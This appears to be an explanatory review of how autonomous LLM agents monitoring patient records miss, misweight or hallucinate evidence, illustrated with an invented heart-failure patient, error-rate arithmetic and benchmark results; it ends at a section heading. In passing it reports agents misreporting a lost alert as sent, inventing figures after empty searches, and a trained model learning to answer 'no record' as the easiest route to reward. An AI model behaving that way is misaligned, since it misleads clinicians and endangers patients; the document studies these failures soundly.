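# Reliability of autonomous AI agents in medical monitoring

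## What a monitoring agent does and how its errors are counted

A monitoring agent is a program that watches a patient's data and judges whether the patient needs attention, without a person starting each check. It uses a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, to fetch data with software tools, assess it, and raise an alert or take some other action. Most of the data is in the electronic health record (EHR), the digital record of a patient's diagnoses, results, medicines, notes and visits. Some comes from scales, blood pressure cuffs and other devices at home. Home monitoring has grown quickly. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) put it at more than 13.5 million services between 2019 and 2023 under Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, and argue that the volume of readings has overwhelmed the clinicians who must act on them.

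Older monitoring software mostly uses thresholds, raising an alarm when a reading crosses a limit that someone has set. *Murj Remote Patient Monitoring Platform Now Available* (Hodson, 2026) describes a platform of this type for heart failure and high blood pressure, which the company Murj released in August 2026. Devices send in weights and blood pressures, and care teams apply limits to them. Thresholds are easy to inspect and give the same result for the same reading, but a weight limit doesn't account for the patient's medicines or a recent hospital stay.

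A trained risk score combines many measurements into one number that estimates how likely a patient is to get worse. Engineers build it by fitting a statistical model to the records of past patients. One example is the Deterioration Index from Epic, a large EHR vendor. The hospital group RWJBarnabas Health linked it to automatic alerts for its rapid response teams, the staff who rush to ward patients in trouble. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that this cut mortality by 18%. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes the same study more cautiously, as finding an association, so the drop in mortality may have other causes. Even a score that works well only computes a number from the inputs its designers chose and does not gather other information.

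A chatbot can read the free text that such a score usually leaves out, but it does nothing about a patient unless a doctor asks. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside the EHR of a European university hospital. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information or draft documents.

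A monitoring agent runs the same kind of language model in a loop. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and counted a system as an agent if it worked in steps where each result shaped the next, called outside tools as needed, kept a memory of the task, or divided the work among several modules. It excluded static prediction and single-turn question answering. A monitoring agent must also start its loop in response to new data or a schedule, not a user's request.

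### The monitoring loop

Mrs. Alder, an invented patient, is 79 and has heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. She left hospital two days ago. At 7:10 a.m. she steps on her scale at home, which transmits a weight of 71.0 kg.

Software finds the new reading and passes it to the language model with the time and a patient identifier. A weight of 71.0 kg means very little on its own, so the model makes tool calls, each of which is a request to another system. A call for past weights returns 67.5 to 68.2 kg for the month before the patient went into hospital, and 69.3 kg for yesterday. The medication list shows furosemide, a drug that makes the kidneys shed fluid, at 40 mg twice a day. A call for recent visits returns a five-day stay in a hospital that belongs to a different health system, so the agent requests the discharge summary.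 There, the doctors recorded a discharge weight of 150 lb and noted that they had halved the furosemide because her kidney function had dipped.

The agent might well have stopped before that last call. Sentinel, the agent that Kim and colleagues tested, has 21 tools. For every reading, it called five of them to get demographics, diagnoses, medicines, visits and past vital signs. It fetched summaries from outside providers for only 29% of readings. For Mrs. Alder, the five routine calls would have returned the weight gain and the old furosemide dose.

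Next the agent has to combine the replies. It converts 150 lb to 68.0 kg, calculates a gain of 3.0 kg in two days, and considers this alongside the halved dose. It may then check her oxygen saturation and find that it was 91% last night, against a usual 95%. Fluid is probably building up again because she now takes less of the drug that removed it. A different scale and a heavy dressing gown could explain a kilogram or so of the gain, but hardly three, and they would not explain the drop in oxygen.

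The agent then assigns an urgency level. The four levels used here come from Kim and colleagues: emergency (a clinician makes contact within 60 minutes), urgent (within 24 hours), monitor (someone reviews the case within 14 days) and not an issue. The agent probably rates Mrs. Alder's case as urgent. It sends a short explanation to the nurse on duty, and the run ends. If it had chosen "not an issue", the run would have ended without a message to anyone. Either way, the run produces a trajectory, the full log of its reasoning, tool calls, replies and final answer.

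### The kinds of record

*Numbers over time* include vital signs and laboratory results, which arrive unevenly. Mrs. Alder's scale transmits daily, her oximeter transmits only when she remembers to clip it on, and a potassium result exists only if someone drew blood. Laboratory results may be reported hours after the draw, so each has two times. Units also differ between sites, and one may record weight in pounds while another uses kilograms. An accurate reading from a home device can still mislead, for instance when Mrs. Alder's husband steps on the scale.

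*Codes* stand for diagnoses, usually from the international list known as ICD-10. They have no units, and the date on a code may be the day a clinician entered it rather than the day the illness began. Codes also accumulate. The patients in Kim and colleagues' study had a median of 19 documented conditions, and one had 399. A code for heart failure is decent evidence that a clinician once made the diagnosis, but weak evidence of the patient's condition this week. Medication lists have a similar weakness because they show what a doctor ordered, which may differ from what the patient takes.

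Clinicians record their reasons in *free text*, along with abbreviations, guesses and paragraphs copied from earlier notes. Xu and colleagues point out that an agent has to rebuild a timeline from entries that different clinicians wrote over many years and that leave much of the knowledge implicit.

*Outside documents* reach the agent through exchanges that let separate providers share records. They can arrive days late, in another hospital's format and units, and partly duplicate what is already in the patient's record. But they sometimes contain the newest information. In Mrs. Alder's case, the tidy medication list was out of date and the outside summary was right, so an agent can't rely on a fixed ranking of sources.

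### Advising, acting unless stopped, acting alone

Agents also differ in what they may do about a judgement. One that *advises* sends the nurse an alert and lets her decide how to respond. One that *acts unless a person intervenes* might book Mrs. Alder a visit for the same afternoon, or schedule a change to her furosemide, and go ahead if nobody cancels within an hour. One that *acts alone* would change the dose and notify the clinic afterwards. A wrong judgement is more dangerous when the agent has more freedom to act, because fewer people see the judgement before it affects the patient. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, call the distinction between recommendation and execution critical and want clinicians to approve every high-impact action. In their account, current agents mostly gather information and prepare work, while people make the final decisions.

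Cadence, a company, runs the largest monitoring service in the 2026 reports. Its "supervised" agents watch daily vital signs and manage medicines for more than 100,000 older adults across over 20 US health systems, according to *Cadence Secures $100M, Partners with Duke Health to Scale Chronic Care AI* (Pennic, 2026). Automated workflows resolve 55% of its vital-sign alerts without human involvement, so for more than half of the alerts the service looks closer to acting alone than to advising. These company figures describe workload, and the 55% includes any alerts the software closed wrongly. Sentinel is also in use with patients, by its developer's account. *Houston Methodist Partners with HealthLeap to Launch AI-Driven Clinical Screening Platform* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital system, has launched an AI platform that continuously screens inpatients for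 malnutrition.

The alert system at RWJBarnabas is the nearest example of acting unless stopped. It alerts the rapid response team without anyone's approval, and the clinicians who arrive can still decide that the patient needs nothing. But a risk score triggers the alert rather than a language model, so the system has a good deal of autonomy without being an agent in the sense used here.

Some medical software already acts alone, but the known case does no monitoring. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah waived its rules to let an AI program handle prescription refills, and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The state's medical board wants the pilot halted, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026).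 That program responds to refill requests, and Duke Cancer Institute's voice agent likewise responds to callers. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the share of calls going straight to triage nurses fell by almost two-thirds in a pilot, and that the institute is now extending the agent to its eight sites in North Carolina.

An FDA-authorized agent that monitors patients and treats them on its own is still in development. In September 2026 ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, named the teams for a four-year, $62.7 million programme to build one, starting with heart failure. The agent would give certain care autonomously and bring in clinicians when needed, and a second AI from Stanford University would supervise it. The teams have 24 months from the award to apply to the FDA. The company Tempus AI plans continuous monitoring,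 with a deeper analysis whenever the system detects a meaningful change. In Atman Health's design, a language model reads records and talks to patients, but a separate rules engine with more than 9,000 explicit criteria makes the clinical decisions (Hodson, 2026, *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*). In Britain, Great Ormond Street Hospital has started a programme to investigate how agents could be used safely in hospitals, according to ICT&health's *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI* (2026).

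It is harder to say how common monitoring agents are overall. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials in which 28% of organizations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. These figures cover agents of any kind, so the share that monitors patients is presumably much smaller. However, 72% of the leaders said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval, and public announcements will tend to omit those. The survey's sponsor, Imprivata, sells digital security and could benefit from concern about this risk.

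### Missing, misweighting and hallucinating

Suppose the nurse never gets an alert about Mrs. Alder. The agent may have *missed* evidence by not requesting the discharge summary, so it never considered the halved dose. It may have *misweighted* the evidence. In that case, it fetched everything and noted the three kilograms, but attributed them to a difference between the hospital's scale and hers. Or it may have *hallucinated*, meaning it stated something the record does not support. For example, it may have stated that she told a nurse by phone yesterday that she had no swelling, when the record contains no such call.

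Mrs. Alder is equally badly off in all these cases, but the errors need very different fixes. Better searching doesn't help an agent that already had the fact and gave it too little weight. A program that checks each of the agent's statements against the record could catch the invented phone call, but it would miss the misweighting error because every measurement the agent cited in that case is real.

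In the counts below, a miss is a case that needed action but that the agent did not flag. Overlooking evidence, misweighting it, and hallucinating can all cause a miss. Each can also cause a false alarm, which is an alert on a case that needed no action. The agent can also make an error and still be counted as correct. If it alerts the nurse because of a potassium result it invented, the alert counts as correct because Mrs. Alder did need attention.

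Silence is the hardest output to check. An alert leads someone to open the patient's record and soon find out whether it was justified, but silence gives nobody a task. Even an agent that only advises is in effect acting alone when it stays silent, because nobody approves the decision not to alert. A nurse who sees no alert also can't tell whether the agent judged the reading harmless, the run crashed, the scale lost its connection, or the alert went to an inbox that no one reads. The log of the agent's run, if there is one, would distinguish some of these cases, but people rarely open a log without a reason. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or silence without enough checking, makes them even less likely to look. The patient's outcome is also a poor guide to whether the agent missed something. The patient may turn up in an emergency department three days later, possibly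 at a hospital whose records the clinic doesn't see, or may take an extra tablet and recover, and then nobody learns that there was a miss.

### Counting the errors

To count errors at all, someone must first settle which cases needed action. That judgement or outcome is the reference standard. Three measures then do most of the work:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of cases needing action that the agent flags.
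- *Specificity* is the share of cases needing no action that it leaves unflagged.
- *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of its alerts that are correct.

Sensitivity and PPV are easy to confuse because both have the number of correct alerts as the numerator. Sensitivity divides that number by all the cases that needed action, while PPV divides it by all the alerts, so PPV reflects what the nurse experiences.

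Suppose an agent with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 10,000 readings, of which 100 (1%) need action. It flags 90 of those 100 and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 990 (10%) of the 9,900 readings that need no action.

| | Needed action | Needed no action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alerted | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Agent stayed silent | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

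The PPV is 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%. Eleven of every twelve alerts are false, from an agent that is right about 90% of the readings of either kind. The cause is the base rate, the share of readings that need action in the first place. With *p* for the base rate, the general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

If 10% of the readings needed action, the same agent would raise 900 correct alerts and 900 false ones, and its PPV would be 50%. To reach 50% at the original base rate with the same sensitivity, it could raise only 90 false alerts, which requires a specificity of about 99.1%. So a clinic with healthier patients can learn rather little from a PPV measured in a study full of very sick ones.

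Plain accuracy, the share of all readings that the agent gets right, is misleading here because a program that never raised an alert would score 99%, while the agent in the example scores 90%.

The 8,920 unflagged readings in the bottom row include 10 misses, so a nurse who checked them at random would go through nearly 900, on average, for each miss she found. By comparison, she would find a real case in about one in every twelve alerts.

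These figures count readings, but a clinic cares about patients. If the agent flags Mrs. Alder when she weighs herself tomorrow, today's reading still counts as a miss in the table, even though she has lost only a day and can still be treated. If the agent repeats the same mistake every morning, the table records many misses for one patient.

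## How evidence in the record gets missed

An agent can miss evidence in the record either because the evidence never reaches the language model or because the model receives it but doesn't use it. For example, the agent might miss that Mrs. Alder's furosemide dose was halved because it never requested the discharge summary from the other hospital, or because the summary arrived in the middle of forty pages of other documents and had no effect on the answer.

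Tests that score only the final answer can't show whether a model ignored a piece of evidence or noticed it but gave it the wrong weight, so the figures below for unused evidence probably include some cases of both.

### When a request goes wrong

Most published tests give agents access to records through Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), the dominant standard for exchanging health data. FHIR stores each item as a resource of a fixed type. A weight or a potassium result is an Observation, a hospital stay is an Encounter, and a prescription is a MedicationRequest. To get Mrs. Alder's weights, the agent searches the server for Observations with her identifier and the code for body weight.

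That search can fail even when all the weights are there. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, built a benchmark of such failures by fault injection, which means inserting known errors on purpose. MedToolFault has six classes of failure, and each could affect Mrs. Alder:

- *Interface drift.* A software update changes the form that a request must take. In the benchmark, the server stops accepting "patient" as a search term for Observations and accepts "subject" instead. The agent's usual request for Mrs. Alder's weights now fails every time, although the server publishes the new term.
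- *Transient errors.* The server is briefly unavailable. The agent asks for the latest potassium result, receives an error and finishes without it, when a second request a few seconds later would have worked.
- *Stale or incomplete evidence.* The server returns an old value or only part of a long list. The agent takes a weight of 67.9 kg from before the hospital stay as the newest one and sees no gain.
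- *Wrong patient.* The reply contains someone else's results. A normal potassium from a different Mrs. Alder hides a dangerously high one from this one.
- *Conflicting sources.* A provisional potassium of 4.9 mmol/L is still sitting in a temporary store after the laboratory has issued a final result of 6.1.
- *Uncertain writes.* The agent orders a blood test, and the connection times out before a confirmation arrives. In half of these tests the order had gone through and in half it had not, with an identical error message. Repeating the order may create a duplicate, and leaving it may mean that no test happens. For a monitoring agent, the write may be the alert itself, and a lost alert is a miss even if the agent reports it as sent.

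Zhan and colleagues used 255 tasks from MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system, 60 of which required a change to the record. They paired the tasks with faults to make 806 tests for each agent. A run counted as a safe success only if the answer was correct and the record contained any required change and no forbidden ones, such as a duplicate order or an entry for the wrong patient.

When a fault was added to tasks that an agent had solved without one, the agent failed 32.2% to 67.8% of the tests, depending on the model. These rates apply only when a fault is present, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often real hospital systems produce such faults.

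All the models were small and open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The main experiment tested eight models from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B ran both with and without extended reasoning, making nine setups. A hospital that keeps patient data on its own computers might well choose a model of this kind. But the results are a poor guide to large commercial models, which may recover from a failed request much more often.

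Zhan and colleagues also built MedGuard, a layer of software between the agent and its tools, to address these failures. It corrects rejected requests by consulting the server's published description of itself, and it retries reads that fail. It re-reads results from the authoritative source, follows long lists to the last page, checks that each result belongs to the right patient, and discards provisional values. Before a write, it lists any equivalent entries already in the record. If the write times out, it lists them again, treating the write as successful if there is one new entry and retrying once if there is none.

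MedGuard raised safe success by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points on the tasks that each agent could solve when there was no fault. Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning gained the most. Across all tests with a fault, its success rate rose from 44.8% to 88.6%, about the same as its rate without faults.

The safety results were less consistent. In the 202 tests per setup that combined a fault with a required change to the record, Zhan and colleagues counted how often the record ended in an unsafe state. The count fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma-3-12B, from 73 to 48 for Ministral-3-8B and from 36 to 13 for Qwen3.5-9B. It rose from 125 to 174 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 22 to 71 for Phi-4-mini, as well as for Qwen2.5-14B and for Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning. A plausible reason for the increases is that an agent stuck on a failed read does nothing, which rarely counts as unsafe. Once the read works, the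 agent acts, and a weak model often acts wrongly.

A simpler remedy would be to instruct the agent to check identities, sources and timeouts itself. Zhan and colleagues tried this in a follow-up with four models. For Ministral-3-8B, the success rate with faults was 49.0% without help, 59.9% with a written checklist and 79.4% with MedGuard. For Qwen3.5-9B, the checklist did not help (53.8% without it, 51.2% with it), while MedGuard raised the rate to 71.8%. So for these two models, software that carries out the check helped more than an instruction to check. MedGuard's advantage over the checklist was unclear for Llama-3.1-8B, and for all four models on a further set of 100 questions about real, de-identified records.

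MedGuard can also do harm. On one set of tasks, it reduced Qwen3.5-9B's successes from 481 to 297 out of 732. When the agent sent an invalid request, MedGuard replaced the server's detailed error message with a generic one, so the agent lacked the information to fix the request and kept resending it. MedGuard also failed in all 60 tests for each of the four models when a completed write took a while to become visible.

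A more basic limit for monitoring is that MedGuard verifies the replies to the agent's requests but doesn't add requests the agent left out, so it would not have fetched Mrs. Alder's discharge summary.

### Empty replies that look like good news

A badly formed search can return a normal but empty reply instead of an error message, with no sign that anything went wrong. Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* that one malformed search parameter is enough to cause this.

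Suppose the agent is checking whether Mrs. Alder has been in hospital recently. It searches for Encounters with the status "completed", but the FHIR term for a stay that has ended is "finished". A strict server would reject the search, but a lenient one finds no matches and returns a valid reply with a count of zero. It would return the same reply for a patient who had not been in hospital for years. The agent concludes that there was no recent admission and becomes more likely to attribute her three-kilogram weight gain to a heavy dressing gown.

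Laboratory results can be missed in the same way, because hospitals use different codes and resource types for the same fact. A search for potassium under the standard code may return nothing at a hospital that files potassium under its own code. An agent that reads "no results" as "no abnormal results" would then conclude, without evidence, that the patient's potassium is normal.

*PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent answers differently when told that FHIR marks a completed visit as "finished". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was given questions about 225 synthetic patients, such as whether a patient had received a vaccine during the latest completed visit. It had to label each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking sufficient evidence. It answered every question twice, once with ordinary wording and once with the note about "finished" added.

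In 900 of the questions, the right label was "insufficient evidence". The agent failed to retrieve the relevant visit in 239 of these (27%) without the note, and in none with it. But its share of correct labels fell from 49.2% to 29.3% with the note. An agent that has found nothing tends to answer that the evidence is insufficient, which happened to be right for these questions. Once it had the visit, it also had to interpret the linked records, and it often got them wrong. Of the 226 answers that changed from right to wrong, 170 were on questions where the agent had found the visit only with the note.

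Scoring a monitoring agent only by its final answers can hide failed searches. Most readings need no action, so the agent will usually be right to stay silent even when a search wrongly returns nothing. The failure does not affect the score until a patient is in danger. To catch it earlier, a tester has to check what the agent retrieved as well as what it concluded.

How often an agent misses the visit in this way depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Terra, a model related to Luna, retrieved the visit in only 186 of 384 such cases without the note and in all 384 with it. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, found the visit more than 99% of the time without any note. The note made little difference to the overall scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results come from synthetic charts and a few question templates, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold in a hospital.

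Training can also make an agent more likely to report that it found nothing. Knorr and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on questions from FHIR-AgentBench, a benchmark of clinicians' questions about real, de-identified hospital records. The training rewarded only correct answers. In 110 of the 424 questions used to check the model's progress, the correct answer was that no matching record existed. The model first learned to give that answer, because it was the easiest way to earn a reward, and learned to retrieve data later. Stopping the training early would therefore have produced an agent that tended to report no matching record. By the end of training, the model answered 77% of the questions correctly, up from 20% before training and compared with 52% for Gemini 3 Flash, which had not been trained on this task.

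The best measurements of what agents do with an empty reply come from outside medicine. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent deliberately flawed requests to live commercial data services from 27 vendors. In one people-search service, a search for the job level "vp" returned 28,417 people, while "vice_president" returned none and no error. The way a service published its rules predicted whether flawed requests would fail silently like this. They produced an error in all 111 cases where software could check the permitted values automatically, but failed silently in 44 of the 61 cases where only a sentence in the documentation described those values.

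Li and colleagues then gave ordinary tasks to twelve models from eight families. One search field accepted 18 terms, but its description gave only one example. Models that used the field chose an invalid term in all 88 attempts. When the researchers listed the permitted terms in machine-readable form, the failures stopped (0 of 89). Of 94 complete runs that ended with an empty reply, the agent tried another search term in 11 and never recovered the data. It told the user that nothing existed in 41% of the 94 and made up a figure in 12%. Most answers included some hedge. Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with the company whose service they used to reach the vendors. None of the services held patient records, but the mechanism would be the same in a hospital system that checks its inputs loosely.

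Some services instead ignored a filter they could not interpret and returned everything, which is harder to notice. If a server ignored the date filter on a search for this week's potassium results, the agent might receive ten years of results and mistake an old one for the newest. Agents also make similar mistakes on their own. *ART* (2026) found that agents on MedAgentBench often failed to retrieve laboratory values that were in the record, and sometimes returned an older value because they had not asked for the results in date order. On the benchmark introduced in *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), agents frequently searched the wrong type of resource or wrote searches so narrow that they excluded the answer.

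An agent may also miss evidence when a tool returns only the first part of a long list. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 biomedical research databases that agents can use and confirmed 91 failures in which a call seemed to succeed but information was missing or altered. Most arose in the databases' interfaces or in the software that connects agents to them. The audit targeted suspected faults, so the count does not measure how common such failures are. The researchers also noticed that the agent generally reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that a list might be incomplete.

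Some of these misses have simple remedies. Li and colleagues suggest repeating an empty search without the filter. For Mrs. Alder, the agent would request all her Encounters, find the five-day stay, and identify the "completed" filter as the problem. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a proposed design for software that summarizes records, would label each part of the record to show whether a search came back empty, the system doesn't offer that kind of data, or an error occurred. A monitoring agent could use these labels to withhold the verdict "not an issue" whenever a search behind that verdict has failed. The labels would not help with the "completed" search, however, because it ran properly and would be labeled as empty.

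### Evidence that arrives and goes unused

Testing whether a model uses the information it receives requires an experiment that rules out failed searches. Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran one in *ObGynLongBench*, using the records of 976 real pregnancies at a single hospital. They derived rules for decisions in pregnancy care from textbooks and guidelines, and found 1,500 points in the records where one of those rules applied. At each point, the model answered a multiple-choice question about what to do next, without seeing anything dated later.

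Seventeen models answered every question in three forms. The first form supplied only the facts needed for the answer, the second supplied all the records from the day of the decision, and the third supplied the patient's full history up to that point. A full history averaged about 31,000 tokens (word fragments) and included about 479 laboratory tests, 82 vital signs and 25 clinical notes. It went directly into the model's input, so the input always contained the evidence needed for the answer.

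| Model | Evidence supplied | Same-day records | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1% | 67.1% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.8% | 61.2% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.4% | 62.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 76.9% | 55.7% | 60.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5% | 58.5% | 59.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 64.0% | 48.1% | 41.3% |

All 17 models did worse with the full history than with the evidence alone, by between 7.6 and 22.7 points. Gemini 3 Flash, the best in both conditions, fell from 79.1% to 68.7%. MedGemma dropped the most, although Google built it for medicine, and it did worse with the full history than with a single day's records. Most of the others did somewhat better with the full history than with one day's records, so the older records did contain useful evidence, but the models got only part of the benefit.

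Even with the evidence supplied, the best model got about a fifth of the questions wrong. Those errors come from medical knowledge or judgement, or from faults in the answer key, rather than from difficulty finding facts in a long record. The key seems fairly sound. Three doctors who had not helped to build the benchmark reviewed 100 questions, and by majority judged 96 answers correct, one incorrect and three uncertain.

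Answering these questions is probably easier than monitoring, because a question about blood pressure at 34 weeks directs the model to blood pressure, while a monitoring agent has to work out which of 479 laboratory tests matters today. However, the records are in Chinese and come from one specialty at one hospital, and models may miss less in other records.

Accuracy also fell steadily as the histories got longer. Xiang and colleagues had another language model rate how well six of the models used the relevant evidence in their explanations, and those ratings fell with length too. Long records may bury the important facts, but later decisions may also be harder, since a longer history usually belongs to a later stage of pregnancy. All 17 models did worse on a patient's later decisions than on her first, by 5.4 points on average. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish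 Electronic Health Records* (2026), some models also got much worse on longer records, particularly when a record exceeded the length the model was built for. The longer records belonged to different patients, however, so the effect of length is again hard to isolate.

An agent's input can also fill up with other patients' data. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (2026), Klang, Omar and colleagues gave a single agent batches of clinical tasks, such as extracting facts and calculating doses. Its accuracy was 73.1% with five tasks in a batch and 16.6% with eighty. When a coordinating program passed each task to a separate agent, accuracy was 90.6% with five and 65.3% with eighty. A clinic that puts a whole morning's readings into one run to save money may therefore miss more of the evidence in them.

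### Letting the agent search

If long inputs are the problem, letting the agent look things up as it needs them may help. Xiang and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, using three Qwen3.5 models. Reading the full history directly gave 59.6% accuracy, while an agent that first identified the decision it had to make and then searched the record repeatedly reached 64.2%. The gain was largest on questions that depended on events spread over several visits.

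With the evidence supplied, the same three models averaged about 75%, so active search closed less than a third of the gap. The other methods closed none of it. A single search that returned the ten most relevant excerpts was about as accurate as reading everything (58.9%) and used roughly a seventh of the text. Prioritizing recent records lowered accuracy on questions that needed old evidence. Summarizing the history week by week gave 57.9% at twice the cost of reading it, and did worst on those questions, presumably because each new summary dropped details that only later proved important.

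*Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) found that the benefit of letting a model search the chart depends on the task. Three models, including GPT-5.3, received either the relevant parts of a fictional patient's chart or only a patient identifier and 13 search tools. Searching helped all three list the patient's diagnoses across several visits, and GPT-5.3's score rose from 0.71 to 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But its score for summarizing a chart fell from 0.34 to 0.14. Long runs sometimes ended without a usable answer, and those counted as zero. Monitoring may well benefit from search because, as in the diagnosis task, the evidence is scattered over time. But an agent that runs out of steps during a search produces no alert, even if the patient needs one.

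Searching can also cause evidence to be missed in the first way, because each additional request can fail or return nothing. An agent that finds nothing should say so. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) compared ways of selecting history for four small open-weight models. Selecting the relevant episodes generally improved their answers, but answering well when the evidence was present did not mean they would decline to answer when it was absent.

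### Do stronger models miss less?

The commercial models in ObGynLongBench are the faster, cheaper versions that companies sell alongside their best ones. More capable models have been given related tests, but not this one. Park and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, on 200 fictional patients. All ten did well at picking out the chart passages relevant to a diagnosis, and at least 74% of their top five choices were relevant. They did less well at reconstructing the patient's list of diagnoses. The open-weight Kimi 2.5 scored highest, at 0.73, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.62. The two tasks are scored on different scales, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the researchers conclude that the models are better at finding evidence than at reconstructing diagnoses. Seven physicians who did a small part of the diagnosis task averaged 0.66, ranging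 from 0.21 to 0.89. The best models were therefore about as good as a typical doctor on these charts and well short of the best one.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 real patient cases. Every system committed to an answer more often than the evidence justified. For some systems, up to a fifth of the correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the case writers had explicitly ruled out. An agent that settles on "not an issue" too early misses any evidence it would have found by continuing to search the record.

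Two studies of capable agents outside medicine found different weaknesses. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) examined scientific investigations, most of them by Opus 4.6, and found that the agents usually came across the decisive evidence but often failed to act on it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) examined general tool-using agents, including GPT-5.6, and found that failures often came from stopping the investigation too soon. Agents that had gathered all the evidence were mostly reliable at carrying out a single action. The tasks may explain the difference, if agents mainly struggle to use evidence that turns up in the normal course of the work and to find evidence they must decide to look for. Monitoring involves both kinds of evidence, since Mrs. Alder's weight arrives automatically but the agent has to look up her discharge summary.

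Stronger models have come out since these tests and will presumably score higher. They are more likely to guess that FHIR uses the word "finished" and to pick out one note among hundreds, but they can't guess a code that a hospital invented and never published.

### Why checking again may not help

Mrs. Alder steps on her scale every morning, so the agent gets another chance each day. Tuesday's check will probably catch what the agent missed on Monday only if its errors on the two days are independent.

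An agent that misses 10% of patients who need action would have a 0.1% chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of missing the same patient in three checks if the checks were independent. Out of 10,000 such patients, it would miss 10 all three times.

Now suppose that the agent always misses 5% of these patients, because something about their records defeats it, and that its average miss rate is still 10%. It must then miss the remaining 95% of patients at a rate of about 5.3%, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10. The share missed three times is

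0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5%. Out of 10,000 patients, roughly 500 now go unnoticed, fifty times as many as before. A single round of testing would not reveal the difference, because both agents miss 10% of patients on any given day. A tester has to run the agent repeatedly on the same patients and count how often the same ones are missed.

Some evidence suggests that real errors cluster in this way. In ObGynLongBench, 240 women had exactly two decision points. Claude Haiku 4.5 got the later decision right 61.4% of the time when it had been right about the earlier one, and 48.8% when it had been wrong. For Qwen3-VL-8B the figures were 60.3% and 51.2%. The difference was small for GPT-5.4-mini (65.9% and 64.4%) and almost absent for Gemini 3 Flash (67.3% and 66.7%).

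These differences are less certain than they look. Haiku was wrong about the earlier decision for about 82 of the women, so its 12.6-point difference has a margin of error of around 13 points either way. All six models that Xiang and colleagues compared showed a difference in the same direction, but they answered questions about the same women, so their results are not independent. Still, the two questions for each woman concerned different decisions, often weeks apart. A monitoring agent answers nearly the same question about nearly the same record every day, so its errors are likely to repeat more often than these did.

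Repeating a check helps mainly when the cause of the miss was temporary. A server that was briefly unavailable on Monday will probably respond on Tuesday, and a late discharge summary may have arrived by then. But a search limited to "completed" visits, or one that uses the wrong potassium code, will miss the same records every day, and a summary on page 30 of a long record is just as easy to miss the next day.

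Using a different model for the second check removes only shared errors that come from the model. In the *SilentProbe* experiment, models from different companies made the same mistake because of how a service had documented its search terms. A second agent that searches Mrs. Alder's record through the same tools may get the same empty reply and agree with the first. A fixed limit on her daily weight is a much cruder check, but it would still raise an alarm because it uses only the number from the scale.

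## How evidence gets the wrong weight

An agent that finds and reads all the evidence can still misweight it. Three patterns recur in the studies below, and each could affect Mrs. Alder:

- *Holding to an early interpretation.* On Monday she is one kilogram heavier. The agent puts this down to her dressing gown and saves that explanation for later runs. On Wednesday she is three kilograms heavier, and it applies the same explanation.
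- *Applying a general rule against the patient's circumstances.* Guidelines recommend several heart failure drugs that she doesn't take. The agent advises starting them all, although she is 79 and her kidney function has just dipped.
- *Letting one striking result override a documented diagnosis.* A blood test comes back far outside the normal range. The agent builds a new diagnosis around it and drops the one her cardiologist recorded.

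### Reassessing a patient every half hour

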